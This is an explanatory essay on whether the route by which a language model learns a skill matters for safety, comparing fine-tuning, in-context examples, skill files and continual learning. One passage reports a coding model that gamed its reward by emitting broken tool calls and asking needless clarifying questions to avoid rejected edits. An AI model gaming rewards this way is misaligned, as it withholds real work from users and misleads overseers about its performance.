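# Does It Matter for Safety How an AI Model Learns a New Skill?

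## What it means for a model to learn a skill, and where the skill is kept

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given some words, it computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats. Chat assistants run on such models, and so do AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks over many steps. A model can gain a new skill when its developers train it before release, when a user shows it examples, when it saves notes and rereads them later, or when its operators continue training it while people use it. AI safety is the field that tries to keep such systems from causing harm. One of its open questions is whether how a model learned a skill matters if the resulting skill looks the same.

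What a model writes depends on its weights, its context and chance. The *context* is all the text the model has to work from at one time, including instructions, examples, documents and its own earlier output. The *weights* are the numbers inside the model, often many billions, that turn this text into probabilities for the text that follows.

Training changes the model's weights. In pre-training, an algorithm runs the model over a very large body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next word, and adjusts the weights to make that word a little more probable. Developers then train the model further, in a stage they call post-training. Fine-tuning applies the same procedure to chosen examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

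After that the weights normally stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the usual order as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Freezing, the step that people overlook, means that evaluators test a fixed model and users then get that same model until the developer releases a new version.

### An assistant and a private query language

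Take a company that keeps its records in a database with a query language of its own. Nobody outside has seen the language, so an assistant fresh from its developer cannot write it. Being able to turn a question nobody has asked before into a correct query is a skill; knowing which table holds the customer addresses is only a fact. The assistant could get the skill by four routes:

- **Fine-tuning before release.** The developer trains the model on a few thousand questions paired with correct queries, then tests and releases it.
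- **Examples in one prompt.** An employee pastes a dozen worked queries above the question.
- **A saved skill file.** The assistant, or a colleague, writes down the rules of the language in a text file, and the software puts that file into the context whenever a query comes up.
- **Weight updates on the job.** Each time an employee accepts or corrects a query, a training step changes the weights.

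Salesforce customers build conversational agents in AgentScript, a language absent from public code. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) tested five models on 100 real tasks in it. With no teaching, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully solved 25%, and no model wrote a working program from scratch. The researchers then gave Opus a compiler to check its drafts, which raised its score to 33%, and tried adding packs of skill files. One pack lowered the score to 14%. After they rewrote only one skill in that pack, the score was 37%. So two assistants can learn the same language by the same route and end up with quite different skills. Anyone comparing routes has to check that the skills are equal before interpreting any other differences.

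That check is difficult, as *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) shows. Chargeishvili taught models FORM, a language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. Large models, the biggest with 756 billion weights, received the first 6,000 characters of a syntax guide in their context. A small model with 8 billion weights was instead fine-tuned on 4,633 examples, which took about 35 minutes on one graphics processor. On open-ended tasks with a determinate answer, the small model produced the right output 18.0% of the time, against 5.6% for the best large model. On two smaller and harder sets of tasks, there was no clear difference. The small model's lead on the open-ended tasks could come from training rather than prompting, or from the very different amounts of teaching the models received, and the experiment was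 not designed to separate these explanations.

### Teaching a skill or bringing one out

Some of what looks like learning is *elicitation*, which means bringing out an ability the model already has. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains why safety researchers care about the difference. People with few resources may be able to bring out an existing ability with little data and computing power, while teaching a new one takes more. Yet the two cases can look identical before any training, because a model that has the ability and a model that lacks it may both fail a test of it.

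One remedy is to let the model try many times. If it succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that answers a query correctly once in a thousand tries will nearly always fail a single-attempt test, but has a 63% chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts. Whether the model counts as having the skill then depends on how many attempts the tester allows.

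Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce with a given amount of sampling and computation. The practical limit is needed because a language model gives some tiny probability to almost any string of text, so without it the set would include nearly everything. In their terms, training elicits a capability when it makes behaviour already in the set more frequent, and creates one when it enlarges the set.

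Their mathematics shows why elicitation can pass for creation. A common form of reinforcement learning rewards good answers but penalises the model for moving far from where it started. The ideal result of such training is

*q*(*y* | *x*) ∝ *p*₀(*y* | *x*) · exp(*R*(*x*, *y*) / β)

where *p*₀ is the probability the original model gave to answer *y* for input *x*, *R* is the reward, and β sets how tightly training holds the model to its starting point. Suppose the original model wrote one particular wrong query a thousand times as often as the right one. The right one overtakes it once its reward is higher by more than β × ln 1000, or about 6.9β. From outside this can look like the sudden arrival of a new skill, though training has only multiplied a probability that was there before. If *p*₀ is so close to zero that the right query never turns up, there is nothing for the reward to multiply.

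Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether reinforcement learning teaches a skill or only amplifies one depends on the state of the model before training. Qu checks whether the model ever produces complete solutions when sampled, and whether it can carry out each step of a solution separately. If it does both, training amplifies. If it can do the steps but never combines them, training has to teach the combination, and if it lacks the steps themselves, training has to supply them. In experiments on three small models, some that could do every step reliably still failed to improve under reinforcement learning, because they never produced a complete solution that could earn a reward. A modest number of worked examples of combining the steps was enough for them to start improving.

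A private query language is a mixed case, because a model that knows ordinary database languages already understands filtering, sorting and joining tables, and lacks mainly the syntax. AgentScript shows the same pattern. Without being taught the language, Opus 4.8 wrote nothing usable from scratch but succeeded on 53% of the tasks that asked it to improve a working program. Results also depend on the test. Without documentation, the models Chargeishvili tested scored zero on two sets of FORM tasks but had some success on another, where the grader gave credit for partial solutions.

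Researchers can get a firmer answer, but only with access that outsiders rarely have. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that takes the model's error in predicting each training answer before learning from it, and subtracts the finished model's error on new examples. The sum of these differences measures how much usable information training put into the weights, but computing it requires the training logs. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) uses an artificial setting in which everything is observable, because with real models it is usually unclear whether a new behaviour was absent before, merely rare, or already in the pre-training data. For most deployed systems, then, "the model learned this" can only mean that the model now does reliably what it did not do reliably before.

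### Four levels of learning

Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, sort AI systems by what changes in them after release. They describe a system by the input *x* it receives and an internal state *z*. The output *y* is a random draw from a distribution that depends on both:

*y* ~ *p*( · | *z*, *x*)

After each turn of a conversation, an update rule computes the next state from the current state *z*, the input, the output and any feedback from the environment. So the same question can get a different answer next week if *z* has changed. At each level, experience can change a different part of *z*.

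In a **frozen** system, the state, including the weights, stays as it was at release, so the same input gives every user the same distribution of outputs at any time. With **in-context** learning, the state also includes the earlier turns of the current session, and it resets when the session ends. **Storage-based** learning adds an external store, such as a memory feature or a folder of skill files, which the system can write to and consult in later sessions without changing its weights. With **parameter-based** learning, experience changes the weights themselves or other parts of the system, such as the way an agent's components fit together.

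A system can combine levels, and a store or a set of weight updates can be specific to one user or shared by all. Most current work concerns the middle levels. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field largely treats learning after release as context management.

Two of the routes to the query language don't fit these levels neatly. Fine-tuning before release produces a frozen system, because the skill is part of the state from the start and the state doesn't change afterwards. Pacchiardi and colleagues also leave out one-off fine-tuning by a customer after release, because the system is not adapting by itself. A dozen examples pasted above a single question are part of the input *x*, and they become part of the state only when the employee asks another question in the same session. A frozen model can therefore learn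 from examples in its prompt, but it can't keep what it learned for the next question.

The full state is far too large to inspect, so Pacchiardi and colleagues summarise it as a profile of capabilities (what the system can do) and propensities (what it tends to do, such as when it refuses). Skills are capabilities, but much of the safety worry is about propensities that shift while the model is learning a skill.

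### What safety requires, and how the routes differ

Four properties matter for safety here. *Oversight* means seeing and judging what a model learns or does as it happens, and stopping it if necessary. For example, a database manager reads the skill file before the assistant may use it. *Auditability* is how well an outsider can find out afterwards what a model has learned and where it learned it, for example after a faulty query has wiped a table.

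*Goal stability* is the degree to which a model's values, refusals and aims stay the same while it learns other things. An assistant that used to refuse to look up colleagues' salaries should still refuse once it is fluent in the language. Teaching a skill by changing the weights could affect goal stability, because the weights also store everything else the model has learned. Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota (2026), in *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?*, found a mild form of this problem with two new programming languages, Gleam and MoonBit. Before being taught the languages, the models they tested, which are now old, solved at most 1% of the hard problems. More pre-training raised the score to about 15%, the largest gain of any method they compared, but made models that could already follow instructions worse at doing so. To avoid this, they trained a version that had never learned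 to follow instructions, then added to its weights the difference between the instruction-following version and the plain one.

*Unlearning* means removing what a model has learned. Exact unlearning produces the model that would have resulted from training without the deleted data. Approximate unlearning adjusts a trained model so that it acts as if it lacked some knowledge, but doesn't guarantee the same result as training without the data.

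The routes to the query language differ in at least six respects that bear on these properties.

| | Fine-tuning before release | Examples in one prompt | Saved skill file | Weight updates on the job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the skill lasts | As long as the model is in use | Until the session ends | Until someone deletes or changes the file | Until later updates overwrite it |
| Which copies share it | All copies of that model | One session | Every assistant that loads the file | One user's copy, or all of them |
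| Whether people can read it | The training data, but not the weights | Yes | Yes, if it is plain text | The logged data at best, but not the weights |
| How to undo it | Go back to an earlier model | Start a new session | Delete the file | Restore an earlier copy and lose all later learning |
| Who chose the data | The developer | The user | Whoever wrote the file, possibly the assistant | Whoever happens to use the assistant |
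| Before or after safety testing | Before | After | Usually after | After |

These entries describe what is usual for each route, and most have exceptions. For example, a developer can write the skill file and test the assistant with it before release, and an outside store can hold strings of numbers that no person can read. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on learning after release, classifies updates by whether they can move a system arbitrarily far from the version that evaluators tested, and by whether people can read them. It treats both as matters of degree and says that some changes to weights may turn out to be readable. Even when people can read a file, they may not be able to predict its effect. Anyone at Salesforce could have read both versions of the AgentScript skill pack, but I doubt that many would have guessed 14% for one and 37% for the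 other.

### Whether only the ability counts

One view is that only the resulting ability matters. AI companies long relied on something close to this view. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* summarized their case for releasing models as the argument that an AI which cannot do dangerous things must be safe. The view fits common sense, since a query that wipes the customer table does the same damage no matter who or what taught the assistant to write it. If two systems give the same distribution of outputs for every input, and continue to do so, no user could tell them apart.

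The rival position is that the route matters as well. Its defenders can accept all of that and still object that testers see only a limited number of inputs on a particular day. Two assistants can respond identically to all of these inputs while their states differ, and because the next update acts on the state, they may behave differently later. What people can do also depends on the state. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that if harmful material is in a document the system looks up, someone can delete the document, but nobody knows how to remove the material reliably from the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that developers choose training data carefully but do not select the data a system encounters in use, and that safety training is no longer the final change to the system if learning continues after it. But the essay does not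 find text safer in every respect, because an agent that keeps all it has learned in files could spread by copying them, without anyone having to steal its weights.

The opposing view, that the route matters, has a weaker and a stronger version. In the weaker version, the route matters only because of what usually comes with it, so a weight update that was readable, reversible and made from vetted data would be no worse than a skill file. In the stronger version, changing a model's weights affects it differently from giving it text to read, even when the two are equally readable, reversible and vetted. To test which version is right, an experimenter has to teach the same skill from the same examples, once in the prompt and once by training, and check whether the model learns the same thing both times.

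## Whether examples in a prompt and training on them teach the same thing

Learning from a prompt and learning by training provably give the same answer for one very simple task, linear regression with a single input. The learner sees pairs of numbers (*x*, *y*) and looks for a multiplier *w* that makes *wx* close to *y*. This is much simpler than writing database queries, but the whole calculation fits on a page, and it has shaped how researchers think about in-context learning.

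### A case where the answers match

The usual way to train *w* is gradient descent, which works out how the error changes as *w* changes and then moves *w* in the direction that lowers the error. Let the error be half the sum of the squared misses:

*L*(*w*) = ½ Σᵢ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

Its slope is Σᵢ (*wx*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ. If *w* starts at zero, the slope is −Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, and one step of size η down the slope gives

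*w* = η Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ

The trained model answers a new question *x* with *wx*, which is η Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ*x*.

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, use the examples in a prompt through attention. Each example supplies a key and a value. The attention layer compares every key with the new question to get a score, multiplies the value by the score, and adds up the results. Ordinary attention first rescales the scores with a function called softmax, so that they are positive and sum to one. Linear attention skips that step. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found weights that make a linear attention layer reproduce a step of gradient descent. In the version that Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023) give in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, the key is *x*ᵢ, the value is η*y*ᵢ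 and the score is *x*ᵢ*x*. The layer's output is

Σᵢ (η*y*ᵢ)(*x*ᵢ*x*)

which is the same sum as before with the brackets in different places.

Suppose the pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 4), the step size is 0.2 and the question is 3. In training, Σᵢ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ is 2 × 1 + 4 × 2 = 10, so *w* becomes 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the answer is 2 × 3 = 6. In the attention layer, the first pair has the value 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and the score 1 × 3 = 3, so it contributes 1.2. The second has the value 0.8 and the score 6, so it contributes 4.8, and the total is also 6. With a step size of 0.1, both methods would give the same wrong answer, 3.

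If we then remove the examples and ask about 5, the trained model still has *w* = 2 and answers 10. The attention layer has nothing to add up and answers 0, because its weights never changed. As long as the examples stay in the prompt, no question about doubling can reveal this difference.

Von Oswald and colleagues set their weights by hand, but they also trained linear attention layers on many randomly generated regression problems. The trained layers either had the same weights or behaved almost identically. Mahankali and colleagues proved that, for inputs from a standard normal distribution, one step of gradient descent is the best a single layer of this kind can do. For a broad class of tasks, this holds even when the relationship between *x* and *y* is curved, so the layer still fits a straight line. In these networks, pre-training fixes the method of learning, including the step size,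 and the prompt supplies only the data.

Large language models use softmax, stack dozens of layers and train on text, so the result may not carry over to them. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected it to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, have a more general result that also covers ordinary attention. In simplified form, suppose attention passes a vector *a* to the next layer when the prompt holds only the question, and *a* + *d* when it holds the examples as well. If the next layer multiplies by a matrix of weights *W*, then

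*W*(*a* + *d*) = (*W* + Δ*W*)*a*, where Δ*W* = *Wda*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

So adding the examples has exactly the same effect as changing the weights by Δ*W*. But *a* depends on the question, so each question needs its own Δ*W*, whereas fine-tuning makes one change for all questions. The identity also holds for any prompt, including one that teaches nothing. It shows that a prompt's effect can be written as a weight change, but not whether training on the same examples would produce that change. A follow-up, *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), extends the algebra but leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

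### How larger models use examples

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, traced how three language models with 3 to 4 billion weights use up to a dozen labelled sentences in a prompt. A prompt might label a complaint about a meal "bar" and a description of a pleasant evening "foo", then end with a new sentence for the model to label. In one of the models, Qwen3-4B, about twenty attention heads (units that each perform attention separately) write the class of each example sentence into the model's internal record at the label that follows it, so that the class serves as a key and the label as its value. At the new sentence, about ninety heads in later layers match its class against these keys and copy the labels that fit. When Gao and Gao replaced one example sentence with a sentence of the opposite class, the odds between the two labels typically shifted by a factor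 of about 18. Replacing it with a different sentence of the same class shifted them by about 8%.

The toy layer also does a kind of lookup, since each example adds its label in proportion to how well its input matches the question. But the language model's keys hold categories learned in pre-training, such as whether a sentence is a complaint. The language model's lookup also doesn't start until some label has appeared twice, while a model trained with a gradient step would learn something from the first example.

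The main rival to the gradient-descent theory treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) traces the idea to work by Xie and colleagues in 2021. On this account, pre-training has given the model a stock of possible tasks, or concepts, *c*, some more likely than others. The examples *D* change how likely each one is, and the model answers by averaging over them:

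*p*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ_c *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) *p*(*c* | *D*), with *p*(*c* | *D*) ∝ *p*(*D* | *c*) *p*(*c*)

Suppose a model knows two rules, "add one" and "double", and pre-training has made "add one" twice as likely. If its prompt contains the pair (1, 2), both rules fit, so when given 3 it answers 4 with probability 2/3 and 6 with probability 1/3. Adding the pair (2, 4) to the prompt rules out "add one", and the model answers 6. Now suppose a model instead learns by training a weight *w* that multiplies its input. A gradient step of size 0.2 on the first pair alone gives *w* = 0.4, so it answers 1.2. Training on both pairs gives 6, the same answer as prompting with both.

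The theories can overlap. Mahankali and colleagues show that pre-training pushes their attention layer towards the Bayesian answer, and that one linear layer can get no closer to that answer than a single gradient step does. Larger models show direct evidence of something like Bayesian beliefs. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models sequences from 40 hidden Markov models, which are simple machines that emit symbols as they move between hidden states. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each state. A linear formula recovered these probabilities from the language models' internal activity, accounting for 83% to 99% of the variation at the best layer. Interventions on that part of the activity left predictions about as good as before, while control interventions made them much worse.

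If examples mainly select among tasks that pre-training has already made likely, then prompting is closer to elicitation than to teaching, and what a model learns from a prompt should reflect its pre-training. *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier sign of this. When GPT-3 was given examples of a numerical function, it favoured increasing functions, though the examples could shift this preference. Experiments are needed to show whether what a model learns from fine-tuning reflects its pre-training in the same way.

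### The same points, learned twice

In *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Confavreux, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave one model the same examples in the same order, either by putting them in the prompt or by fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on them. Each example was a pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99 with one of two meaningless labels, "Baz" or "Rud", and there were up to 200 examples per label. When the pairs are plotted on a grid, a straight line separates the two labels, and the researchers varied its angle. The grid has only 10,000 points, so they could test every possible input, which nobody can do with a real assistant.

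In the main model, Llama3-8B, prompting with examples and fine-tuning on them reached similar accuracy at similar speed, and both labelled nearly all the training examples correctly. Apart from the fine-tuned model's higher confidence, a tester looking only at the scores would have called the skills the same.

However, the maps of the model's answers across the grid looked different. With examples in the prompt, the model tended to extend a label along a whole row or column when it had already seen one of the two numbers. It also pulled the boundary towards the diagonal, as if the task were to pick the larger number. It placed a 30-degree line too steeply and a 60-degree line not steeply enough. These patterns remained at 200 examples per label, after accuracy had levelled off. Fine-tuned models also did better when the line was horizontal, vertical or diagonal, but the pull towards the diagonal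 was weaker. This fits the Bayesian picture, since pre-training makes comparing two numbers a familiar task.

The order of the examples could prevent in-context learning completely. When the two labels strictly alternated, the model gave every new pair of numbers the next label in the pattern, even if that pair appeared in the prompt with the other label. This happened in all ten random sets of examples, while patterns that repeated every eight examples had little or no effect. The problem is milder but common in ordinary tasks. *Order Matters* (2025) reports that rearranging a fixed set of examples changes accuracy about as much as choosing different examples, and that a good order for one dataset rarely works for another. An employee who alternates between two kinds of worked queries in a prompt could get worse answers than a colleague who pastes the same queries in a random order.

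Confavreux and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity for different inputs. In the early layers, the activity looked similar whether the model had learned from examples in the prompt or from fine-tuning. By the middle layers of the fine-tuned model, the activity had collapsed into two opposite directions, one for each label, and retained little else about the input. With examples in the prompt, the model kept varied information about the numbers through all layers. The researchers suggest that the collapse may explain why fine-tuned models sometimes do poorly on unfamiliar inputs, but their evidence is correlational.

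It is less certain how much of this is due to fine-tuning itself. The collapse was weaker with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices instead of all the weights, though the result still looked far more like ordinary fine-tuning than like prompting. Fine-tuning also has many training settings, unlike in-context learning, and the researchers did not try them all. The row, column and diagonal habits appeared in Qwen3-8B and in two Gemma models with 12 and 27 billion weights, some of which learned the task less well than Llama3-8B. The habits were weaker when adjectives ordered from "Abysmal" to "Amazing" replaced the numbers. Confavreux and colleagues conclude that models of this size infer the task using expectations from pre-training and do not literally carry out gradient descent.

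### Reversing and combining facts

The grid experiment tests new cases of the same task. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) tested conclusions that follow from the material but are not stated in it. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on sets of invented facts or put the facts into its context, and asked the same questions in both cases.

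One dataset, from earlier work by Berglund and colleagues, has 3,600 statements about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time". For the celebrities in the test, the name always came before the description. The researchers gave the model the description and scored four names as possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The model was right nearly every time with all the statements in context, but almost never after fine-tuning on them, which is much worse than guessing. Fine-tuning had taught it to prefer names that had followed a description in training, and the right names never had. Berglund and colleagues called this failure the reversal curse.

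The gap was smaller on other tests. In-context learning still beat fine-tuning on 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"). On 69 syllogisms, fine-tuning did better than chance, but in-context learning did much better. The largest dataset described 110 categories of animals and objects in 2,200 short documents, with nonsense words in place of the real ones. The fine-tuned model got some reversals right on this dataset, probably because other facts supported them. For example, a model that has learned that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has a second way to conclude that eagles are birds. In-context learning still did better on reversals and deductions, although for the largest datasets the researchers put only an eighth of the documents into the context. When a category appeared in just one training fact, in-context learning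 helped very little.

These are tests of facts. The closest Lampinen and colleagues came to testing a skill was an invented procedure for transforming formulas, loosely modelled on taking a derivative. In preliminary experiments with this procedure, in-context learning worked better than fine-tuning when there were few examples. Adding more examples improved fine-tuning but made little difference to in-context learning.

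The advantage of putting facts in the prompt also depends on the model. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat in-context learning on some questions, including syllogisms. Developers can also remove much of the advantage by having a model write out the consequences of the facts while they are in its context, then adding those consequences to the training data. Fine-tuning on the enlarged data often beat in-context learning.

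Reasoning before answering also helps, but only partly. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) repeated the comparison with the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash and used reinforcement learning to train it to reason about facts in its weights. On syllogisms, it then did about as well as a model with the facts in context, and the improvement carried over to a second set of facts that this training had not included. On the celebrities, plain fine-tuning failed even with 16 attempts per question. The reasoning model got some right by recalling one name after another and checking whether each fitted the description, but it still did much worse than a model with the facts in context.

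Even when training does fix reversals, the model may not have learned that both directions express the same fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each training statement and had the model fill them in from the rest. This raised a small Gemma model's score on the reversed celebrity questions from near zero to 45%. When the name was never hidden, the score fell back to zero. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, and a linear test could not distinguish such a pair from two unrelated facts. The model seems to have stored two separate entries instead of one fact that it could use in both directions.

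### Where fine-tuning does better

Some studies find that fine-tuning generalises better than prompting with examples, and part of the disagreement comes from unequal comparisons. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that earlier work had compared fine-tuned models with prompted models of a different size, so it was unclear whether poor results on unfamiliar data came from fine-tuning or from the experimental setup. Their comparison of equal-sized models is often cited as evidence that fine-tuning generalises well. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, add that in some studies favouring prompting, models were fine-tuned for as little as one pass through the data.

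Ghosh and colleagues tried to compare fine-tuning and prompting fairly by teaching 18 open models artificial languages, which have exact grammars and cannot have appeared in pre-training. Both methods used the same example strings and no instructions. The researchers then tested whether each model gave a correct new string a higher probability than a string with a single error, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing and 1 a perfect score. After fine-tuning on enough examples, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With 32 examples in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for the Qwen family. Prompting worked worst with symbols that are rare in pre-training text, while fine-tuning worked much better with them.

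Fine-tuned models usually did better than prompted ones on new strings from the language they had learned. The two methods did about equally well on languages with altered grammars, and both succeeded only when the change was slight. Ghosh and colleagues also compared which strings were easy or hard under each method. The two rankings were fairly similar when the model had seen few examples but became less similar as it saw more, although one might expect two learners to converge as they approach the same correct grammar.

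The direction of the difference also depends on pre-training. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) asked in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* whether models apply a simple rule to a new case or compare it with examples they have seen. Small transformers trained on artificial data mostly used rules when generalising from information in their weights, and comparison when generalising from information in their context. Models trained on language also used rules to a significant degree in context, and larger models did so more. A developer therefore cannot apply one fixed correction for how a skill was taught, such as assuming that prompting always generalises more widely than training.

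### Testing one route and relying on the other

Suppose the company with the private query language runs its safety tests while a set of worked queries is in the prompt. Later it fine-tunes the assistant on the same queries to free up context space, and finds the same accuracy. Equal accuracy is weak evidence that the two versions fail on the same requests. If each answers 95% of 10,000 yes-or-no questions correctly, they may disagree on none of them or on as many as 1,000. Only some wrong queries delete a table, and the fine-tuned version, which never went through the safety tests, could be the only one that writes them.

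A test of the fine-tuned version can also understate what the prompted version can do. Suppose an assistant was trained on documents that state what each employee earns, always giving the name before the salary. It may fail when asked who earns a certain salary, and a tester might conclude that it cannot reveal this. The results of Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the same assistant could answer easily if those documents were in its context.

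These experiments favour the stronger version of the view that the route matters, at least for what a model learns. Confavreux and colleagues used the same readable data, chosen by the same people, for both prompting and fine-tuning, and the models still learned different habits. But they did not measure refusals or values, where fine-tuning can have effects far outside the task. In emergent misalignment, for example, training on one narrow bad behaviour can lead to broad bad behaviour. The differences also do not make one route safer in general, since the order of the examples threw off prompted models and the order of the words threw off fine-tuned models.

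Testing a model with examples in its prompt provides some evidence about a version fine-tuned on them, and vice versa, because both start from the same model and the same cases are often hard for both. To find out how much evidence, a tester can give both versions the same questions, including some that reverse or combine what the examples stated, and compare their answers one by one. The tester also needs to ask the fine-tuned version about unrelated subjects, with no examples in the prompt, because the changed weights affect those answers too.

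## How a released model can go on learning

A company's database changes as people add tables and rename columns, so an assistant that learned to query it in March can be writing broken queries by June. To keep up, the assistant has to learn about the changes and retain what it learns. *Continual learning* is learning that happens after a model's release and lasts, either in stored text or in the model's weights.

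*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, sorts methods by when the learning happens, where the result is stored and what drives the update. Researchers used to have one combination in mind, in which training on new data changed the model's weights, and they tried to keep the model from losing old abilities. Much of the newer work on language models stores the result as text.

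### Learning by writing things down

Praising or correcting an assistant in a chat does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out. If the assistant remembers the correction next week, some program has saved text and put it back into the context.

The simplest method is the memory note, which the model writes at the end of a session to record what a later session should know. The software places the note at the top of the next context. *When Memories Get Good* (HunterJay, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a version with two layers. Short notes are always in the context, while long documentation stays on disk until the model opens it. For the query language, a note might give the time zone of the date columns and the folder that holds the list of tables.

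Writing such notes is hard because the model has to work out what it learned in this session and what any fresh copy would already know. It also has to guess how a fresh copy will react to the note. HunterJay finds that some models, such as Kimi K2.5, bring up irrelevant notes in every conversation.

A second method saves whole attempts. The software records each question, the query the assistant wrote and whether the employee accepted it. When a new question arrives, a search program finds the most similar records and copies them into the context, where they work like any other examples in a prompt. The assistant may therefore get different examples for each question. The method needs some good attempts to start from, because an assistant that almost never writes a correct query fills its store with flawed ones.

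Skill files hold general instructions instead of single cases. Harrington and colleagues ran eight continual-learning methods on the same small model, and two of the methods write such instructions automatically. ACE keeps a playbook and adds, keeps or drops individual entries, because a model that repeatedly rewrites the whole file tends to reduce it to generalities. GEPA revises the standing instructions at the top of the prompt. The model reflects on its failures and proposes altered versions, a program scores these on a handful of test questions, and the best version goes forward.

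Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sells a service that reorganises stored memories on a schedule, a process it calls dreaming. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents*, dreaming reviews past sessions and memory stores and extracts patterns, such as recurring mistakes or preferences that a team shares. Customers can let the changes take effect automatically or have someone review them first. With automatic updates, a habit that the assistant picked up from one employee could shape its answers to another before anyone has reviewed the change.

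Developers could also train models to write better notes. In HunterJay's sketch of this, a model writes notes after a task, and a fresh copy attempts further tasks with them. The reward depends on both performances, minus a penalty for length. About 89% of the further tasks would be similar to the first and 10% quite different, so that the model also learns when to ignore a note. HunterJay has not tried this, and warns that it might push models towards very dense notes that are hard for people to read. I think that would be a bad trade for safety, since readability is the main advantage of stored text.

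### Changing the weights on the job

The direct alternative is to fine-tune the model on recent experience. For example, engineers could collect the queries that employees accepted each week, train the current model on them and deploy the result. Nothing needs to go into the context afterwards. But HunterJay argues that a day's or even a month's work at one company is too little data to teach a model anything new reliably, though it may bring out what the model already knows.

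Reinforcement learning can also use the failures. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose the assistant writes four queries and only one works. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average is 0.25. The working query scores 0.75 above average and the others each score 0.25 below, so training makes the working query more likely and the others less likely.

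Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, does something like this with paying customers. It collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) from people using its coding agent, Composer, and turns them into rewards based on signals such as whether a user kept an edit or sent a dissatisfied follow-up message. The company then adjusts all the model's weights and, according to Daily Dose of Data Science, tests the new version before releasing it. A new version can go out every five hours.

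The measured gains were small. According to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's report, users of Composer 1.5 kept its edits 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. The model also found ways to avoid bad scores without doing better work. It learned to emit broken tool calls, and to put off edits by asking needless clarifying questions, since a reply that only asks a question contains no edit for the user to reject. Cursor's staff had to notice this stalling in the model's behaviour, whereas anyone could have read about it if the model had written it as a rule in a skill file.

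Updates need not touch the whole model. LoRA leaves a weight matrix *W* alone and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product the model adds to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has 8 columns and *A* has 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The company can keep one add-on for the query language and another for customer letters, attach whichever it needs, and detach them to get the original model back.

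Test-time training makes the shortest-lived weight changes. In the version that Harrington and colleagues used, In-place TTT, the model takes a training step on the input itself while answering, with no human labels, and then resets before the next input. Weight changes usually last, but these disappear sooner than a chat does, so nothing builds up across inputs. When the researchers trained the model on six years of company filings to predict share prices, its accuracy with In-place TTT never clearly differed from the untrained model's.

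### Why new lessons damage old ones

The main technical obstacle to weight updates is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old abilities as a model trains on something new. The one-weight learner that doubles its input, with *w* = 2, shows the cause. If it is then trained on a single new pair, (1, 3), the error is ½(*w* − 3)², and each step moves *w* towards 3. After training, the learner answers 15 instead of 10 for an input of 5. The error has no term for doubling, so training does nothing to preserve it. A language model has billions of weights, but its skills share them, and the error from training on queries alone has no term for customer letters. Training can weaken a model's refusals in the same way.

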